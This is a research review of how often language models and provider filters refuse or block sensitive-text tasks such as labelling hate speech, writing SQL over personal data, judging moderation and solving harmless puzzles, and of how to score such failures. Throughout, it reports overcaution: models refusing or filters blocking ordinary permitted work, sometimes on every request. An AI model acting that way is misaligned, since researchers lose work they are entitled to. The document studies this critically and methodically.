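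Prompt wording strongly affected refusal rates for some models. Adding "Only answer with the label" cut refusals from 52% to 0.01% for Qwen1.5 32B and from 40% to 0.01% for Gemma 2 9B. Also telling the model that it had to pick an option made little further difference. The same instructions increased refusals for Llama 2, with the 7B model going from 61% under open wording to 84% under forced choice. Averaged over all 16 models, forced choice reduced refusals from about 20% to 12%, but hardly any individual model matched that average.

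Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used two statistical methods to compare the four factors and found that the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. One method was logistic regression, in which a coefficient *β* multiplies the odds of refusal by *e^β*. The offensiveness task had a coefficient of 4.16 compared with entailment, so its odds of refusal were about 64 times as high. For politeness the coefficient was 2.06, or about eight times the odds. The Black persona had a coefficient of 2.62 compared with the atheist one, or about 14 times the odds. Wording is the factor a researcher can change most easily, but the regression gave each wording a single coefficient for all models, so it could not capture how the same sentence helped with Gemma 2 and hurt with Llama 2.

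A forced label is not necessarily a good one, of course. A model that would have asked for more context now has to guess.

### Which hateful posts draw refusals

Im and colleagues looked at the people a text attacks, whereas Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues varied who was supposed to be judging it. The task was detoxification, or rewriting a hateful post in inoffensive language. They used three English datasets with the neutral posts removed, which left about 47,000 posts, and gave nine models the same instruction: "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning."

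Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% (Qwen3 30B on the Davidson dataset) to 32.5% (Mixtral on HateXplain). HateXplain had the most refusals overall. Its posts name more social groups than those in the other two datasets, which Im and colleagues think leads models to overestimate the harm.

To see which targets drew refusals, they calculated a bias ratio for each kind of target *c*:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of refused posts that concern } c}{\text{share of all posts that concern } c}$$

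A ratio above 1 means the models refused such posts more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. Race and ethnicity, sexual orientation, culture and socioeconomic class fell between 1.16 and 1.30. Gender and sex had the lowest ratio, at 0.81.

Multiplying a group's ratio by the model's overall refusal rate gives roughly the refusal rate for posts about that group. The result is approximate because one post can attack several groups. If a model refused 10% of all posts, it would refuse about 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender. A researcher comparing xenophobia with misogyny would then lose about twice as large a share of the xenophobic posts as of the misogynistic ones.

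The ratios do not adjust for the toxicity of the posts, which also mattered. For almost every model, the refused posts scored above the dataset's average on an automatic measure of toxicity. If posts about nationality tend to be more toxic, that would explain part of their higher ratio. Sentence length and grammatical complexity made no consistent difference.

It is less clear whether swear words cause refusals. Im and colleagues conclude that they play a smaller role than toxicity, because only about half of the refused posts in Davidson contained any, and about a fifth in HateXplain. But those shares can't rule out swearing unless they are compared with how common it is in each dataset as a whole. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), which asked models to write replies to hate speech, found that a model from the company Cohere was particularly sensitive to explicit insults aimed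 at women. The trigger may well differ between models.

Im and colleagues also tested five models in five other languages. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Each language had its own dataset, so the gap may reflect the posts as much as the language. Even so, researchers comparing countries can expect the share of missing labels to vary between languages.

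These rates probably overstate how often a model would refuse to label a text. A rewritten post has to keep the meaning of the original, so the model must produce a politer version of a hateful claim, whereas a label doesn't repeat the claim. Im and colleagues also counted partial refusals, in which the model did the job but added moral advice, and a labelling script could usually still read a label followed by such advice. They used another model, Phi-4, to find the refusals, and it agreed with human annotators on about 84% of a test sample. The pattern across groups is more likely to carry over to labelling than the rates, since it reflects what the models react to, but a labelling job may not show the same ratios.

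### Personal data

A text can also be sensitive because of whom it describes. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2025) studied this with a different task in *Text-to-Refused-SQL*. They asked models to turn plain-English questions, such as "List the email addresses of all patients with heart disease," into SQL, the language for querying databases. Anyone who can run such a query already has access to the data, so the researchers treat a refusal to write it as a false refusal.

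They built 319 databases from public health datasets and added invented personal details, such as names, email addresses and dates of birth. A model wrote 15 questions for each database. A third involved no personal information, a third involved identifying details, and a third combined these with sensitive details such as a diagnosis. Seven models then wrote the queries.

Llama 2 refused up to 97% of the questions. Llama 3 refused up to 18% and Llama 3.1 up to 9% of questions of the most sensitive type when the prompt included no example records. Phi-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini refused less than 1% throughout.

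The scoring rule inflates the higher figures. Sullutrone and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as refused if any of the five was a refusal. If each answer has the same independent probability *p* of being a refusal, the chance of at least one in five is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5$$

A rate of 97% then corresponds to a *p* of about 50%, and a rate of 9% to about 2%. These conversions are rough because real prompts differ in how risky they look. But a labelling program usually requests only one answer per text, so the single-answer rate is the relevant one.

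Many refusals had little to do with what the user asked. With a system prompt that stressed safety and ethics, Llama 2 refused 58% of the questions that involved no personal information, such as how many patients the hospital had admitted that day. The prompt for these questions still included the names of database columns for personal details. Llama 2's average refusal rate rose from 6% when the system prompt told it to be helpful, respectful and honest to 78% when the prompt also listed the kinds of harm to avoid. Models also refused more often when a question concerned one individual rather than a group.

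Telling a model that a request is legitimate can increase refusals. When Sullutrone and colleagues added a statement that the user had permission to access the data, including personal information, and that the model should therefore not refuse, refusal rates more than doubled in almost every setting and reached 40% for Llama 3. The explicit instruction not to refuse may have resembled an attempt to bypass the models' safety rules, so a plainer description of the project might cause fewer refusals. Interviews with survivors of firearm violence also drew refusals, despite a stated research purpose.

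There is little evidence from classification itself, and it seems to show a milder problem. In the incarceration study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 labelled every hospital note that Azure's filter let through, even though a patient's jail record is highly sensitive personal data. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that identity terms alone can trigger refusals in a labelling task, but their prompts described imaginary people.

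### Should a model stop when the content is harmful?

The discussion so far has treated refusals of harmless tasks as errors, but Chu and colleagues argue that a model should judge the content as well as the task, and stop when a harmless task contains harmful material. They compare the model to professional translators, who are expected under their code of ethics to turn down material that could harm the public, such as instructions for making weapons. Translation is a harmless task in itself, but translating such instructions makes them available to people who could not read them before.

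To find out whether models stop in this way, Chu and colleagues needed harmful texts. They had a model without safety training write 2,500 passages and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. The passages fell into ten categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and graphic violence. They combined every passage with nine harmless tasks, which gave 12,213 responses for each of nine models:

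- Translation, polishing and summarising depend mostly on the supplied text.
- Extending the text, explaining it and writing a story from it mix the text with the model's own knowledge.
- Writing in a given style, writing posts on the passage's topic and a dissemination task draw mainly on the model's own knowledge.

The same moderation classifier judged whether each response was harmful. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful output for 4.0 of the nine tasks per passage, Qwen3 for 3.9, Gemini 3 Pro for 3.5 and GPT-5.2 for 3.2. Llama 3 had the lowest average, at 0.2. GPT-5.2 produced harmful output more often than the much older GPT-4 Turbo (1.9), so newer models were not always stricter. Translation led to harmful output for 51% of passages, the highest rate of any task, compared with 7% for writing on the same topic. Graphic violence led to harmful output most often and hate least often.

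None of the nine tasks is classification, and the figures are not refusal rates, because a response counted as harmless whether the model refused or produced a bland summary. Three models appear in both this study and that of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, and the two measures are only loosely connected across them. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B rarely produced harmful output, and they refused 77% and 23% of the offensiveness prompts, respectively. Gemma 7B also did fairly well by Chu and colleagues' measure, with harmful output in 12% of cases, but it refused only 0.19% of the offensiveness prompts. A model can evidently be careful with harmful text and still label it.

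One of their follow-up experiments may help to explain why questions about offensiveness draw so many refusals. They asked six models to check whether a hateful passage was safe before translating it. Harmful output fell sharply, by 72 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the models' verdicts matched what they did next in more than 93% of cases. The models could recognise hateful text but often translated it anyway unless they were prompted to check it first. Asking whether a post is offensive may prompt the same check and so lead to a refusal, although nobody seems to have tested this on labelling tasks.

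Content-level refusal is much harder to justify for labelling than for translation, because a label passes on almost none of the text. A label chosen from *k* categories carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, or about 3.6 bits for the twelve categories of political violence in the Pakistan codebook. That is too little to reconstruct something like a bomb recipe. A translation reproduces the whole passage, and Chu and colleagues' passages averaged 311 tokens.

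Their own results are consistent with this. The three tasks that depended most on the supplied text produced harmful output for 32% to 51% of passages, compared with 7% to 15% for the three that depended on it least. Because they judged harm by the output, a reply of just the word "hateful" would almost certainly count as harmless.

The comparison with human professionals also changes when the job is labelling. A translator may turn down an extremist pamphlet, but content moderators and research assistants read such material in order to classify it. Chu and colleagues had two people label a sample of 400 harmful passages to check their dataset, and the team could not have done this check if the labellers had refused on principle.

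*DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that work with images, allows for a middle course between refusing and simply complying, which it calls "safe completion", when a harmless task involves a potentially harmful picture. A bare label comes close to this because the model does the task without repeating the material. A researcher who also asks for a long quotation as evidence requires the model to repeat the material, which gives it more reason to decline.

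Two kinds of labelling remain hard to defend on these grounds. In the first, the label itself can be dangerous, as when a yes or no tells someone whether a nerve agent recipe would work. In the second, the label can create sensitive information about a person. Sorting named people by their probable sexuality or political loyalties could get them arrested in some countries, even if every post they wrote was innocuous. In both cases, however, the harm comes from the task, and a model can decline it without any rule about harmful content.

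## Do commercial models fail more often than open-weight models?

Commercial models do not necessarily fail more often than open-weight models run on the researcher's own computer, although they have more ways to fail because a filter can block a text before the model processes it. Some open-weight models refuse often even without a filter. Llama 2 13B declined 87% of the offensiveness prompts in the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, and locally run Llama models refused 44% of requests about the interviews with survivors of firearm violence.

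Failures also depend on who runs the model as well as who made it, which gives three arrangements to compare.

### Three ways to run a model

The owner of a commercial model controls both the model and its filters, and either can prevent the researcher from getting a label. The researcher can reword the prompt and loosen any filter that the owner has made adjustable, but cannot change a fixed filter like the one that CRADLE Bench encountered at Google. The owner can change the model or the filter without notice and will eventually retire both. For example, Anthropic has loosened the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 since June 2026, so nobody can now repeat a study that used the model that month under the same conditions.

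When an open-weight model runs on a hosted service, its tendency to refuse comes from the weights, but the host may add its own filter. For example, the weights of DeepSeek's V3 model are public, but DeepSeek's service returns "Content Exists Risk" errors, which do not come from the model. The host can change the filter, run a compressed version of the weights to save money, or drop the model. Researchers can still run the same weights on another host or a local machine, so a later team could retest the refusals, though not the filter's blocks. If a text fails on the hosted service but the same weights label it locally, the host's filter or settings are the likely cause.

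A model on the researcher's own computer can refuse or return malformed output, but no outside filter can block the request. Only the researcher can change the model's behaviour, by rewording the prompt, adjusting the settings or retraining the weights. Someone who keeps the weights, software, prompts and settings can rerun the study years later, with small differences if the model's word selection is partly random. The refusal rate will be stable but may be high. Hardware is the main limit, since the largest open-weight models need far more memory than a single consumer graphics card has.

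### The same model on a server and at home

The cleanest way to measure the effect of hosting is to run the same model as a commercial service and from its open weights. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, did this with DeepSeek as part of a much larger study of 15 models. They collected more than 700,000 replies to 1,118 sensitive queries about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally unsafe topics, in 13 languages. They distinguished hard moderation (outright refusal) from soft moderation (including partial answers, evasions and false statements).

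DeepSeek's rate of soft moderation was 15.2% higher in relative terms when it ran locally than when it ran through its owner's API. For example, if the API version evaded 20% of the queries, the local version would have evaded about 23%.

The result counts against the idea that running a model locally stops it from evading queries, but it does not show that the local version failed more often overall. DeepSeek's filter may have blocked some of the queries that the local version evaded, and a blocked query can't also receive an evasive answer. The models were also answering questions and provocations, which is a different task from labelling them.

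The project also found that a hosted model's behaviour can depend on the researcher's location. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated its replies to German political statements about 74% more often when the queries came from India than when they came from Brazil. Two teams that run the same code in different countries may therefore lose different texts. A local model does not receive the researcher's location unless the prompt mentions it.

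### One commercial model against eight open-weight models

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* allows a fairer comparison than most, because one commercial model and eight open-weight models received the same texts. One task was to improve tweets about six contested topics, including abortion, atheism and Donald Trump, and the other was to turn single-sentence arguments about topics such as the death penalty and school uniforms into posts. The researchers worded each request in three ways, collected five replies to each wording, and used Llama 3.1 70B to identify refusals.

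On the tweets, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 8.89% of requests, about twenty times the rate of OpenAI's commercial gpt-5.6-luna (0.45%). The gap nearly disappeared on the arguments, where both the texts and the task were different. There, gpt-oss-20b refused 1.11% of requests and gpt-5.6-luna refused 0.86%.

The other seven open-weight models refused between 0.32% and 1.85% of the tweet requests and between 0.07% and 0.41% of the argument requests. Of the nine models, gpt-5.6-luna had the second-lowest refusal rate on tweets and the second-highest on arguments. A researcher who had run only one of the two tasks could have concluded that commercial models refuse less often or more often than open-weight models, depending on the task.

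The two OpenAI models also differ in age and probably in size, though OpenAI does not publish the size of gpt-5.6-luna. Size seems to make a small difference. The study included a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, which gives six comparisons over the two tasks. The larger model refused less often in five, but never by more than about 0.3 percentage points, which is far too little to account for gpt-oss-20b's 8.89%.

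Some of that 8.89% may not be refusals. The researchers told the judge to count empty or garbled replies as refusals, and they excluded a reply if it failed either of two judgments. The prompts also differed between models. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the researchers began each reply with the words "Final post:", which makes an apology less likely. The models that reason before they answer, including both of OpenAI's, only received an instruction to begin that way. This could have raised their refusal rates, but the two Qwen models received the same instruction and refused no more than 0.57% of the tweet requests.

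Editing also makes the model reproduce offensive material, so the rates would probably be lower if the model only had to label each tweet as for or against abortion.

### Refusals among small local models

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, measured refusals in tasks much closer to ordinary labelling. They asked five open-weight models, each with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to rate texts for toxicity, sentiment, politeness and offensiveness, or to name the emotion in them. In some prompts they simply asked for a rating, and in others they asked how a person with particular traits, such as an age, a race or a religion, would rate the text. They mainly wanted to know whether adding these traits brought the models closer to human raters.

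The toxicity task used comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Llama 3.2 3B refused 4.01% of the time, about fifty times as often as Qwen2.5 7B (0.08%), though both are open-weight models and neither ran behind a filter. A small DeepSeek-R1 model refused 1.72% of the time, Gemma 3 12B 1.12% and Mistral 7B 0.89%. Across all tasks, Qwen refused at most 0.11% of the time and Llama at least 1.72%.

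Llama also refused 3.61% of the time on sentiment, although that dataset is about attitudes to age and contains sentences that describe people as old or young. There is little reason to refuse such texts, so the personas probably caused some of these refusals. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training makes it especially cautious at a small size. But they tested only one size from each family, so they cannot separate the effect of size from that of each company's training.

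On offensiveness, Llama 3.2 3B refused 3.29% of the time in the study by Kamruzzaman and colleagues but only 0.10% of the time in the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, which also used personas. The two teams worded their prompts differently, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues sometimes combined several traits in one persona, which may explain the difference. Since the same model's refusal rates on the same kind of task differed by a factor of more than 30 between studies, a gap of that size between a commercial model in one study and an open-weight model in another would be weak evidence of a general difference between the two types.

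The offensiveness results also seem to contain an error. They list 892 refusals for Gemma as 0.83% and 645 for Mistral as 0.99%, which can't both be right if the models rated the same number of texts. The toxicity results do not have this problem.

### A judge that would not judge

Commercial models can differ from one another even more. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, set out to compare the replies that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 give through their APIs and their websites. In October 2025 they sent both models 100 sensitive statements by each route. The statements ranged from a question about Tiananmen Square to "I hate Jews!" and a request for help killing a head of state.

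The team gave each judge a statement and the two replies to it, and the judge chose one of four labels: the API reply was more moderated, the website reply was more moderated, both were equally moderated, or neither was moderated. This judging task is text classification with sensitive material, so it is more directly relevant to a labelling project than the editing tasks are.

The team planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the judges, but it blocked every request to judge moderation, citing safety reasons. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each returned a label for all 200 pairs of replies, 100 from Gemini and 100 from ChatGPT. The program retried GPT-4o up to five times after an invalid reply, so some of its first attempts may have failed.

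Gemini 2.5 Flash had replied to the same statements through the same API when the team sent them without the judging instructions, so the statements alone do not explain the block. The paper gives no block code, so it is unclear whether a filter or the model caused the block. The paper also omits how many requests the team sent before giving up, and a 100% failure rate over five requests would be much weaker evidence than the same rate over 200.

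Replacing a judge that fails can also change the results. GPT-4o rated ChatGPT's website reply as more moderated than the API reply in 18% of pairs, compared with 78% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% for the two human annotators working together.

### 585 blocked puzzles

The most recent figures on filters come from *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a benchmark of 600 logic puzzles, each with a single correct solution. In September 2026, Eisner reported results for 25 models and counted requests blocked by a provider's filter separately from those lost to connection failures. Filters blocked 585 of the 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, but none with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or the open-weight Qwen 3.8-27B.

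The puzzles are harmless. The sample Eisner prints has ten scraps from a shipping record, including an invoice, a receipt and a photograph, that together show who signed for which crate. Other puzzles are set in a manor, a hotel, a theatre or an observatory. Fable 5.1 could solve them, scoring between 0.91 and 1.00 for the facts it recovered in the 14 puzzles it answered.

Among Anthropic's other models, filters blocked 206 attempts with Claude Fable 5, 176 with Claude Opus 5 and 155 with Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 puzzles, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 answered 591. Anthropic's models alone cover nearly the whole range from no attempts blocked to all attempts blocked.

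The results for Opus 5 suggest that how a puzzle was presented mattered more than its subject. A fifth of the puzzles stated the problem directly in formal terms. Filters blocked all 120 of these, but only 56 of the other 480, or about 12%. Eisner does not identify what triggered the filters. The most likely cause seems to be something in the prompts other than subjects such as crates or hotels. In a labelling project, the equivalent would be the codebook or the output instructions, which are sent with every text.

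The puzzle benchmark shows that filters can block harmless texts, and that experience with one of a company's models doesn't reliably predict how the next will behave. It can't show how often Fable 5.1 would block posts about suicide or abuse. That rate could be much lower, because a filter that reacts to the form of a logic problem may not react to a distressing story.

Eisner counted connection failures separately from filter blocks. GPT-6 Astra lost 50 puzzles to connection failures, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost 157, slightly more than Sonnet 5 lost to its filter. Kimi K3 had no filter blocks, but a researcher who counted only missing answers would have judged it about as restrictive as Sonnet 5.

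### How hosted models change

A hosted model's failure rate can also change within weeks. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tracked three hosted models during the summer of 2025 by asking them to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. Overall, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's service refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese translation, so the open-weight model's refusal rate was between those of the two commercial models.

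Most of the gap between the refusal rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 comes from refusals that cite length. Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both rates would be a little over 1%. The stated reason is not always convincing. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China on the grounds that it was too long, but it repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases.

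Refusal rates also vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 refused pages about American politicians most often, especially those about Joe Biden. The ranking of the models therefore depends on whether a researcher is studying Chinese censorship or American elections.

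The unannounced changes on Israel and abortion were abrupt. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1. GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. These percentages are based on only about ten pages per topic. GPT-5's 20% came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

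They sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each to find out whether chance could explain the rise. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, but never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. The rise was therefore probably not due to chance, but a single run can miss a text that the model refuses three times out of four.

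Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 repeated 173 pages (5.5% of the collection) in some rounds and refused them in others. GPT-5 did this with 62 pages, DeepSeek with seven in English and three in Chinese. Part of GPT-4.1's inconsistency may come from the study's procedure, because from mid-August the researchers shortened a page and tried again whenever a model responded that it was too long. Still, DeepSeek's results suggest that a hosted model can be quite consistent, at least over one summer.

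### The rates side by side

The table gives the share of requests that a model refused or a filter blocked. It leaves out connection failures.

| Task and texts | Date | Commercial models | Open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve tweets on contested topics | 2026 | gpt-5.6-luna 0.45% | Local: gpt-oss-20b 8.89%, seven others 0.32–1.85% | *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* |
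| Turn arguments on contested topics into posts | 2026 | gpt-5.6-luna 0.86% | Local: gpt-oss-20b 1.11%, seven others 0.07–0.41% | *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* |
| Repeat Wikipedia pages on social issues | Summer 2025 | GPT-4.1 3.9%, GPT-5 1.2% | Hosted: DeepSeek-V3 2.5% (English), 2.7% (Chinese) | *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* |
| Rate the toxicity of social media comments | 2026 | None tested | Local: Llama 3.2 3B 4.01%, Qwen2.5 7B 0.08%, three others 0.89–1.72% | Kamruzzaman and colleagues |
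| Judge which of two replies to a sensitive statement is more moderated | October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash 100%, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 0% after any retries | None tested | Lipphardt and colleagues (*Dual Standards*) |
| Solve logic puzzles in harmless invented documents | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 97.5%, Fable 5 34.3%, Opus 5 29.3%, Sonnet 5 25.8%, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra 0% | Qwen 3.8-27B 0% | Eisner |

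Four rows contain both kinds of model, and in each row the failure rates of the two kinds overlap. In the two editing tasks, gpt-5.6-luna's failure rate is within the range of the open-weight models. In the Wikipedia task, DeepSeek's failure rate is between those of the two OpenAI models. In the puzzle task, Qwen ties with the commercial models that had no blocks.

Failure rates vary much more within each kind of model than between the two kinds. On tweets, gpt-5.6-luna has a failure rate of 0.45%, against a median of 0.72% for the eight open-weight models, whose rates range from 0.32% to 8.89%. On arguments, the small gap reverses, with 0.86% for gpt-5.6-luna and a median of about 0.30% for the open-weight models. Among commercial models, rates range from zero to 97.5% on the puzzles and from zero to 100% on the judging task.

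The near-total failures in the table all involve commercial models, but this doesn't show that commercial models are more prone to them. The judging task had no open-weight models for comparison, and on the puzzles only four models, all from Anthropic, lost many attempts to filters. Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, came close to near-total failure at 87%.

Comparisons between rows are much weaker evidence. Llama 3.2 3B's 4.01% and gpt-5.6-luna's 0.45% differ in who controls the weights, but also in task, text, date and almost certainly model size. Repeating a Wikipedia page is a different request from rating an abusive comment, and the puzzles contain no sensitive text. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, while GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are from 2026. The local models have at most 70 billion parameters, so the table provides little evidence about the largest open-weight models.

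The models labeled sensitive material in only two rows of the table, the toxicity ratings and the judging task, and each of those rows includes only commercial or only open-weight models. The table therefore can't show which kind would return more labels for the same collection of hate speech or survivor interviews.

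## How can a researcher identify and score failed outputs?

A program can sort most failures using the information that comes with a response, before anyone interprets the text. It should run five checks in this order:

1. Transport status: did a response arrive at all? A timeout carries no information about the text, so the program can send the request again.
2. Block code: did a provider filter stop the request or the reply? Some services report a block as a success, and a blocked reply can contain partial text, so this check has to come before any search for a label.
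3. Stop reason and token count: did the model finish its reply or run into the length limit?
4. Label parser: does the text give one label from the scheme?
5. Judgement of the remaining text: if there is no label, did the model refuse, hedge, ask for more information or do something else?

Only the fifth check requires interpretation, and the other four handle most responses before they reach it. This matters when refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 posts, and a judge misclassifies 5% of the responses it reads, whether or not they are refusals. If the judge reads every response, it finds 95 of the 100 refusals but also marks 495 of the 9,900 valid labels as refusals, so about 84% of the refusals it reports are false. Removing the valid labels with a parser first prevents those 495 errors.

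The program should also record which check a response failed, so that blocked requests stay separate from refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* makes this distinction in a study of 16 models, each sent 200 harmful requests. In 2% of cases, an API error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. The model declined in its own words in 77% of cases and complied fully or partly in the other 21%. The researchers left the blocked requests out of their analysis of how models refuse, because the model had written no response to them.

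*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) counted filter blocks as model refusals. When Azure's filter returned error 400 for "How do I hunt down a human?", Mittal scored the result as a refusal by o4-mini, the model that would otherwise have answered. Mittal also stored a marker for filter blocks so that a later analysis could separate them from the model's own refusals.

### A 12-token limit and 932 missing ratings

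Token counts showed that one researcher's explanation for a set of failures was wrong. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) asked seven models to rate "a human" and "an AI system" on eight attributes, such as creativity and trustworthiness. Each prompt was in English or Chinese and required a number from 1 to 7 for one attribute of either the human or the AI system. Tian limited each reply to 12 tokens.

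Of the 6,784 responses, 932 (13.7%) contained no usable rating. The rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 48.8% for Mixtral 8x7B. Tian's parser, using only the wording, classified 408 of the 932 as cut off, 395 as refusals, 70 as hedges, 41 as malformed and 18 as numbers outside the scale.

In the version first submitted to the journal, Tian described the invalid responses as mostly genuine refusals. Tian withdrew that description because the token log showed that 915 of the 932 responses had ended at exactly 12 tokens. Some were cut off while giving a rating, such as Mixtral's "As a responsible and honest assistant, I would rate the emotional". Others were plainly refusals, such as Phi-4-mini's reply that it could not score individuals because doing so would be "both unethical and impr", which also ended mid-sentence.

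However, the token count does not prove that the limit caused all 915 failures, because a refusal longer than 12 tokens also ends at the twelfth token. All 1,024 of Mixtral's ratings ended there too, including the 524 that the parser could read. A program should therefore store each reply's stop reason and parse even the replies that reached the limit.

A better test is to allow longer responses. In September 2026, Tian ran the same prompts on the same seven models with limits of 12 and 150 tokens, collecting 3,584 responses under each. With the longer limit, the share of valid ratings rose from 84.7% to 87.7%, and failures fell by about a fifth, from 550 to 441. Nearly all of the gain came from Mixtral (44.1% to 53.7%) and Nemotron-Mini (69.7% to 80.9%). Even with the longer limit, the parser classed 145 of Mixtral's 512 responses as refusals and 60 as hedges. The original description lacked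 good evidence, but it may have been partly right for Mixtral.

The 12-token limit caused more failures in two models that reason before they answer. All 1,024 responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were empty, as were 621 of 640 from Nemotron-Super. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Nemotron-Super rated everything and gpt-oss-20b gave 917 valid ratings. Its other 107 responses were refusals or questions about which human or AI system the prompt meant. Counting empty responses as refusals would have given gpt-oss-20b a refusal rate of 100%, although it failed only about 10% of the time with the longer limit.

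The parser can also turn a refusal into a label. If Tian's first parser found no digit, it searched for a spelled-out number anywhere in the text. The Chinese phrase "yí gè" ("a", literally "one unit") contains the word for "one", so the parser scored some Chinese refusals as ratings of 1. It also extracted numbers from replies that only repeated the scale. The same error can occur with word labels. For example, "I can't say whether this post is hateful" contains the valid label "hateful".

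Tian's stricter parser accepts a number only if it is the whole reply, begins or ends the reply, or is explicitly presented as a rating. This parser and the old one gave different results for 26 responses. Tian coded these by hand without seeing either parser's output, and the hand codes matched the strict parser on 20 and the old one on two.

Tian hand-coded 226 responses, chosen to over-represent difficult ones. The strict parser extracted the same value as Tian in 93.4% of them. Estimated agreement across the full collection is higher, at 99.0%, because most of those responses were a bare digit. It seems harder to tell why a label is missing than to tell that it is missing. Agreement on the type of outcome was lower, at 87.2%, and most disagreements were over whether a reply was cut off, a refusal or a hedge.

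### Phrase lists, model judges and human readers

The simplest way to find refusals in the remaining text is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but the phrases go out of date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A list built around apologies would now miss most refusals by these companies' models. Phrase searches can also miss implicit refusals, where the reader has to infer that the model is declining. These made up about 10% of refusals in the study.

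Phrase lists also produce false positives. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' list included "no,", which could begin a real answer. Mittal used 48 phrases and also counted any reply of fewer than 30 characters as a refusal. This length rule is sensible when the request is for a tutorial or a tweet, because a reply that short is unlikely to contain one. In a labelling project, it would count nearly every valid label as a refusal, since a label such as "RIOT" has only four characters.

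Mittal sent a reply to a model judge only if it contained refusal language and was longer than 200 characters. This saves money, but a long refusal with none of the 48 refusal phrases would count as compliance without reaching the judge.

A language model can judge each unparsed reply, even when the wording is unfamiliar. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* used GPT-5.5 to decide whether a reply complied fully, partly or not at all, and the model's verdict matched the human one on 95 of 100 examples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.857. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well, with a kappa of 0.848.

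Their codebook has a rule that labelling projects could use, which is to score a reply by what it provides rather than by what it says it will do. A reply that opens with "I can't help with that" but then gives the label counts as an answer, and one that promises to help but never gives a label counts as a failure.

Judges can also fail on sensitive text. GPT-5.5 refused to classify 0.5% of the responses in that study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every request in the judging task that Lipphardt and colleagues planned for it. The judge therefore needs the same five checks.

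### A recheck of 218,901 refusals

A weaker judge can be wrong far more often, as Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) found when they checked theirs in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave 26 models 864 opinion-survey questions covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and asked for answers on the surveys' own scales. Some prompts asked the model to imagine being from one of these countries, and others asked how an average person there would respond. To detect refusals, the researchers used a phrase list and then a small model, Gemma 3 4B, as a judge. The judge marked 218,901 replies as refusals.

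Three people reviewed 500 of these and decided by majority that 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer. They rarely disagreed (kappa 0.976). The disputed replies followed three patterns. Some models wrote that they had no specific data and then estimated a number anyway. Others declined to give a personal opinion but offered a number as an illustration. A third group answered as an AI assistant when the prompt had asked for an answer as a resident of the country.

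Zahraei and colleagues had also built a rule-based screen to find such replies. It flagged 138 of the same 500, and the reviewers confirmed 123 of those. They disputed none of the 345 replies that it classified as clear refusals. Across the whole collection, the screen flagged 79,818 replies, or 36.5% of the supposed refusals, as probably not genuine.

The rise from 27.6% flagged in the sample to 36.5% in the full collection is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error for a random sample of 500 would be only about 2.2 percentage points. The sample may have contained too few replies from the models that wrote the longest replies, where many of the judge's errors occurred. The broad finding holds with either figure, since the judge was wrong about at least a quarter of the refusals it reported.

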